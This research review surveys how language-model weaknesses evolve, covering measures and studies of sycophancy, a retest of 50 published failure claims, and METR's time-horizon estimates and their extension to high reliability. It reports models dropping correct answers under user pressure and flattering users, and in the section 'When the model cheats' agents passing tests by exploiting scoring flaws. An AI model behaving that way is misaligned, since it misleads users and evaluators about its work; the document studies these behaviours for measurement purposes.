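$$\text{push} = \ln\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)} - \ln\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(x)}.$$

Here *a* is the model's own answer and *x* is the one the user suggests. The model's probabilities are *p*₀ without the suggestion and *p_s* with it. The first term is *a*'s initial lead. With two options, the answer changes only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

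Suppose a base model gives its answer a probability of 90% and its tuned version gives the same answer 99%. The log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.2, and ln 99, or about 4.6. If a user's claim lowers both by 3, the base model's probability falls to 31% and its answer changes, while the tuned model's probability falls only to 83%. Counting changed answers would make the tuned model look more independent, although the claim influenced both equally.

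The researchers applied this measure to 13 versions of open models with seven or eight billion parameters, from base models through successive stages of tuning. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to claims from a professor than to claims from an unreliable source. The tendency to give up an answer in conversation, however, mostly came with tuning. When the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, base models largely kept their answers, while every tuned model dropped its answers more often than its base model did, regardless of how confident it had been in them.

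Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 saved stages of training. They gave each model a short moral account, such as one in which someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict and then had the user dispute it. In most of the models, the tendency to give in to the user was already present before tuning, and tuning could strengthen or weaken it.

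In one of them, OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion at first raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points, and by 59 points after 2,000 more training steps. The jump came when the developers added instruction-style text to the later part of pretraining. Some recent base models have therefore already been trained on text that resembles instruction-tuning data, which may explain part of the disagreement with Yao and colleagues. It can't explain all of it, because another model showed the effect at the first stage that Huang and Cai measured.

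Huang and Cai found that a model's weak points (the questions on which pressure has most effect) form largely during its own tuning. They tested this on Tülu-3 8B, first allowing for verdicts that changed even without pressure. Knowing the model's weak points at an earlier stage of tuning, after training on human preferences, removed 85% of the remaining prediction error. Knowing the weak points of a model tuned differently from the same base removed only 19%. Two models can therefore be about equally sycophantic on average but give in on different questions, so an audit of one may reveal little about the other.

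Sycophancy also shows no clear trend across commercial models. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard requests for advice to 54 models from eight companies, with half of the requests leaning towards one choice and half towards the other, and measured how far each reply favoured the user's side. They found no steady increase among newer models. Their measure covers one-sided arguments, agreement and flattery, so it doesn't show whether newer models abandon correct facts less often.

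Sycophancy can be common even when its trend is flat. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a study in which 11 models, including GPT-5, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Sycophancy can also change within a single model. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, recalls that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, days after releasing it, because users complained that it praised even harmful ideas. OpenAI admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate approval when tuning the model. Sycophancy is hard to forecast from model size or release date because a company can quickly increase or reduce it.

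### What happened to 50 published weaknesses

The broadest evidence on kinds of error comes from Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they repeated the original set-up on the newer models and fitted a trend line to the size of the effect against release date. They counted a claim as expired if the line's value on 30 September 2026 was a fifth or less of the effect in the original paper.

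In one of the original studies, from 2023, 55% of the references in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. The claim that models invent references could count as expired at a fifth of that rate, 11%, when a typical model would still invent about one reference in ten. The improvement went much further than that. Queen and Zou report that recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invent references, although some models still do.

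| Verdict | Claims | Share, % | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44 | Miscounting letters, inventing references, missing facts in the middle of long texts, abandoning right answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34 | Learning that A is B but not that B is A, inventing names of software packages, favouring longer answers when judging |
| Persists | 8 | 16 | Mostly preferences and judgements |
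| Strengthened | 3 | 6 | Favouring a model's own writing when judging, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

Most of the claims that no longer hold concern failures of ability, while most of those that persist or grew concern preferences and judgements. One plausible reason is that developers can easily check whether a model has counted letters correctly and reward it for doing so. Flattery can't be checked against a correct answer, and users may even reward it. Reward training could also explain why models' random numbers have become more uneven, since it tends to concentrate probability on the answer a model is already most likely to give, but Queen and Zou's retest can't establish the cause.

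This division is a better guide to how errors will change than broad labels such as "sycophancy". Six of the eleven claims about sycophancy and deception no longer hold for newer models, but the tendency to praise what the user prefers grew stronger. A forecaster who treated sycophancy as a single weakness would get one of these changes wrong.

### How long a weakness lasts

UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports that the weaknesses disappeared about 16 months after publication on average. Queen and Zou estimated this time only for expired claims, leaving out the 28 that had not expired, so the average probably understates how long a newly published weakness will last. Suppose researchers published ten weaknesses three years ago. Four disappeared after 10, 14, 18 and 22 months, and six are still present. The average for the four is 16 months, but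 eight of the ten lasted longer than that.

Individual lifetimes are also imprecise. The shortest that UA.News mentions is about six weeks, for the habit of overcomplicating simple math problems. But the 20 models came out over 26 months, only about one every six weeks, so the data can hardly distinguish a lifetime of six weeks from one of three months. Overcomplicating a problem wastes time and computation but doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer, and the habit's disappearance doesn't show that longer reasoning never harms accuracy. In the experiments by Hägele and colleagues, though, longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones.

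Queen and Zou published their results as a web page without peer review. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) argues that slower publication would have made the results stale. His example is an April 2026 paper reporting that doctoral students outperformed generative AI on written questions. It tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The result may be correct for that model, but a reader who takes it as a description of current AI is using a two-year-old model to predict how newer ones perform.

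### One weakness, two verdicts

Queen and Zou classify models' tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged as expired. But in the same month, researchers at University College London presented a study for UNESCO that found this weakness in all 15 models they tested. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*, accuracy on climate science fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly disputed correct answers. Eight out of ten switches to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection.

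*ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026) reports that accuracy fell when users argued with the model, but not when they merely introduced themselves as climate scientists, policy advisers or sceptics. In most cases, "I don't think that's right" was enough to lower it.

Both results can be true. The London researchers kept arguing for several rounds, which gave each model more chances to change its answer. Queen and Zou base their conclusion on a trend across many models, and they note that an expired weakness may still be strong in some of them. The effect also varies with the model and the phrasing of the objection. In earlier studies that Yao and colleagues cite, chat models dropped between 10% and 80% of their correct answers depending on these two factors.

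Reusing the original prompts lets testers compare old and new models, but it can't show whether an improvement extends beyond those prompts. Developers may have trained a model to keep its correct answers when a user objects in general, or only in conversations that resemble the published tests. Testers would have to try newly written objections on the same models to find out which.

Models that answer as many questions in one language as in another may still answer them less accurately. Queen and Zou found that models no longer leave noticeably more questions unanswered in Arabic than in English. But in the climate study, average accuracy was 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, and the same model gave different answers to nearly half of the questions depending on the language.

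### Dated forecasts and uncatalogued errors

How well a list of known weaknesses predicts the failures of newer models depends on when the list was made. Even for a fixed model, test results go out of date as the tasks change. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examines 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming problems. It uses a model's success rate on one month's problems to predict its rate on a later month's. With related models grouped together, the predictions are off by an average of 8.2 percentage points for problems one month newer and 18.7 points for problems twelve months newer. A company that tested a coding assistant last year therefore has reason to test it again on current work, even if it hasn't changed the model.

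According to UA.News, Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, told *Nature* that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. If the share of invented references fell from 55% to 5% while people asked for twenty times as many references, the number of invented ones would still rise by about 80%.

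The choice of weaknesses to retest introduces a further bias. Researchers find weaknesses by testing current models and tend to publish the most striking failures. Model B from the earlier example fails 20 scattered questions out of 100. Suppose its successor also fails 20, independently of which ones B failed. On average, the successor will fail four of the questions on B's list and 16 others. Someone who retests only B's list will find that 80% of the known failures have disappeared, although the error rate hasn't changed.

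Real models share many errors, so the bias is smaller in practice, and it is far too small to explain the near disappearance of invented references. But the 44% figure describes widely cited weaknesses, which developers are especially likely to have noticed and corrected, so it can't be applied to errors that nobody has catalogued. The 6% figure for weaknesses that grew can't be applied to them either, because a weakness that first appeared in 2026 would not have been among the 50 claims.

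To estimate how many new weaknesses appear, researchers would have to search each generation of models equally hard, using tests they chose before seeing any results. A new test can show that models fail at a task close to one they do well. In the climate study, models were 72% to 89% accurate at judging whether a single policy, such as a ban on building nuclear power stations, would increase or reduce warming, but 33.8% accurate, no better than guessing, when the question combined two policies. Retesting older claims would reveal a failure like this only if someone had already published it.

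## Time horizons and the reliability they imply

Forecasters can also sort a model's errors by task length. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled every few months as new models have come out, and many forecasts of AI progress extend the trend. People who rely on a model usually need it to succeed far more than half the time, but METR has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon.

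### From human task times to a success curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and defined the length of each of those tasks as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. Each model attempted every task about eight times, and the researchers scored each attempt as a success or a failure.

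For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}, \qquad T_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The second equation gives the horizon *T_p* at any success rate *p*. At 80%, the fraction in brackets is 1/4. Among models released between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days, rising from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The 80% horizons were one-sixth to one-quarter as long.

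A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each task in the mixed third, two thirds of its failures come from tasks it never completes, and a second attempt would succeed after only about one failure in six.

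### Two task suites and a correction

METR has since changed both the tasks and the fitting. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports a larger task suite with more than twice as many long tasks.

| | Older suite | Newer suite, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5, 50% horizon | 138 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% horizon | 289 min | 320 min |
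| Claude Opus 4.5, 95% interval | 110 to 1,268 min | 170 to 729 min |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. The newer suite lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised those of recent models, which makes the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had to use the old estimates for pre-2023 models.

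In March 2026, METR corrected its fitting program, which had mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve too shallow. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a corrected horizon of about 4.9 hours on the newer suite. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was just under 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that the suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

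In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a work week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Because the tasks have changed again, the ratio of a work week to Opus 4.6's 12 hours doesn't measure the growth between the two models.

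METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more certain than its estimate of any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error affects all models alike, so it mostly leaves the trend unchanged. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for models, so a model could multiply its horizon several times in that range with only a small gain in ability.

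### From 50% to 99%

On the older suite and before the correction, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two values determine the logistic curve, with 1/β = ln(27/289) / ln 0.25 = 1.71 and β = 0.585. Each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by a third. The formula gives a 99% horizon of 289 × (1/99)^1.71 = 0.11 minutes, or about 7 seconds.

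Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, that a mistake at any step ruins it, and that the risk is the same for each minute of human work. Success then decays like a radioactive substance with a half-life of *h*:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad T_p = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

A model with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is always 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

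| Success rate | Logistic curve through both values | Constant risk per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 min | 289 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 93 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 44 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 min |

Nobody has measured either of the 99% figures. Kwa and colleagues considered their data too limited for a confident estimate even at 95%.

The curves separate because the risk of failure falls more slowly on the logistic curve as tasks get shorter. With a constant risk per minute, a task a tenth as long has about a tenth of the risk. On the logistic curve, with β at 0.585, it has about a quarter of the risk. A user therefore has to shorten the task much more under the logistic curve to cut failures from 20% to 1%.

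Ord found that the constant-risk curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as the logistic one, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. The 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a quarter of its 50% horizon, close to the third that a constant risk implies. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is about an eleventh, which is much harder to reconcile with a constant risk.

Ord had noted that the curve could be shallower because some tasks are riskier per minute than others. If a model had a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 24 hours on the other half, its 50% horizon over the whole mixture would be about 3.4 hours and its 80% horizon would be 41 minutes. This is a fivefold gap like the one Kwa and colleagues found, even though every task follows the constant-risk rule. But the 99% horizon would still be 1.7 minutes. For it to fall to seconds, the model would also have to fail occasionally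 on tasks that are almost trivially short.

Models occasionally fail short tasks, and these few failures strongly affect the whole fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve can be steeper, which brings the two horizons closer together. Errors in the estimated task lengths also flatten the curve. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so some tasks that count as short are actually long.

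METR tried about a dozen ways of fitting Opus 4.6's results. Reasonable choices changed its 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The disagreement grows quickly at higher reliability levels. METR's figures imply a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds on the usual logistic curve and about 2 minutes if every model's curve has the same slope. Ord's rule, applied to the 12-hour horizon, gives about 10 minutes. A user who needs 99% reliability could therefore leave the model alone with five-minute jobs according to Ord's rule, but not according to the other two estimates.

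### Whether reliable horizons grow as fast

A short 99% horizon would matter less if it were doubling as quickly as the 50% horizon. METR expects this, because the two horizons it can measure have grown at similar rates. In the original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The previous best at 80% was 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 then doubled the 50% horizon on the same suite but raised the 80% horizon by only two minutes, so the ratio between the two horizons rose from about five to about eleven.

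One model may be weak evidence, because the interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to 21 hours. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also stopped widening. METR's March figures put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, so both horizons had grown considerably. If the gap goes from fivefold to tenfold and then stays there, the 80% horizon falls behind by one doubling and then grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon.

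METR's comparison of curves also suggests that the changing gap may be noise. The curve that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks used one slope for all models. With a shared slope, the ratio between any two horizons is the same for every model, so the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons all double at the same rate. But the shared slope is an assumption, and there are too few short tasks to test it at 99%.

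The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, or about 128 days. METR's estimates of the doubling time for the 50% horizon are 131 days since 2023, which is about the same rate, and 89 days since 2024, which is faster.

Evidence from real work is less encouraging about the length of task that agents can complete reliably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks for the company's own researchers. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could manage at a low success rate had more than doubled in seven months. In *The Most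 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates an 80% horizon from OpenAI's figures and finds that it grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

Impossible requests could produce this pattern. If 10% of researchers' requests are too ambiguous for anyone to fulfil, an agent must complete 56% of the rest to reach 50% overall and 89% of the rest to reach 80%. It cannot reach 99% at any task length. Naam adjusted the level of OpenAI's 80% horizon for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, though the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

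### When the model cheats

A horizon also depends on what the tester counts as an error. Agents sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, and human reviewers then decide how to score them.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the decision about how to score cheating affected the estimate more than any choice of curve. METR reported in June 2026 that the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if it dropped the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR calls none of these figures robust, and the last two are far above the 16 hours that its suite could reliably measure.

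If a model makes ten attempts at a long task, completes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four, its success rate is 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on which of the three rules is used. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, raising the success rate from 30% to 70% at a fixed task length multiplies the estimated horizon by about 18.

The three rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often a user would get finished work, but it may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. Dropping the runs removes the tasks on which the model was most likely to cheat, which may also be the hardest for it. Counting cheating as success measures how often the output passes an automatic check, which matters to someone who plans to rely on that check. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. At four months per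 doubling, forecasts that extend the same trend from these two figures will differ by about a year and a half.

### What a 50% bar tells a user

METR's main reason for using 50% is statistical. According to Ord, a horizon is easiest to estimate robustly at that success rate. At 99%, a tester has to distinguish one failure in a hundred from two or three, and even 300 attempts without a mistake would only just establish 99%. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time, and that a few broken tasks would have a large effect. If scoring errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could have a 99% horizon.

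People don't reach 99% reliability on these tasks either. Professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 timed attempts at METR's two sets of longer tasks. METR calculates task lengths from the successful attempts alone. When ErnestScribbler included the failed attempts, the models' horizons rose by between 28% and 47%, because the tasks were harder for people than the times from successful attempts suggest.

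The critics accept most of this but object to how people use the number. Ord points out that many kinds of work need a success rate of 99% or much higher. Assuming a constant risk of failure per minute and the seven-month doubling time of early 2025, he calculated that the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon. A four-month doubling time shortens the delay to about two years. On the logistic curve for Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon is more than 11 doublings behind the 50% horizon, so the delay is nearly four years even with a four-month doubling time.

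Naam objects that benchmark tasks are also much cleaner than real ones. From the companies' own data, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 80% horizons he infers from the models' scores on a general index of ability are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Some of this gap arises because METR times professionals who come to each task without background, as a new contractor would. In one of METR's experiments, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in its software as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's researchers estimated how long a task would take them, this difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to a factor of between two and seven. Naam's benchmark figure is also extrapolated from the index rather than measured by METR. But the remaining gap still matters to users, who know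 how long a job takes an experienced colleague and would expect too much of the agent if they ignored the gap.

Whether an agent fails also depends on things other than task length, and a single time horizon averages over them. In OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Kwa and colleagues found that, at the same length, models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with changing conditions or limited resources. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test from the November update in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

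Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organization. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Public forecasts of horizons concern success rates of 50% or 80%, and some have been too high and others too low. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, the best model that month, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Six months later, METR measured a horizon above eight hours for Opus 4.6.

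In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate in case progress was speeding up. By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered the forecast much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model's horizon could have been well below her prediction or far above it. The work week reported for GPT-6 Astra in November, about 40 hours, is above her central forecast and at the top of her range, but METR measured it on the new tasks.

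The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, also concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

A forecast can be far off about the time horizon on a given date but only slightly off about when that horizon is reached. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's page noted that the fastest curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 was at 25 minutes, which the commenter took as strong evidence against the curve. At the end of the year Opus 4.5 was at 27 minutes, about a ninth of the forecast. But Naam's copy of METR's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, only a few months after the predicted date. The exact delay is uncertain because the suite changed and the intervals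 are wide.

Forecasters have also underestimated what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast*, which measures this ability with a set of tasks, used data up to April 2026 to predict that the 50% horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. When the same researchers tested GPT-6 Astra a few months later, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put it at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is uncertain because Astra came close to solving the whole set, but even the low end of the confidence range, which runs from 8 minutes to an hour, is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.
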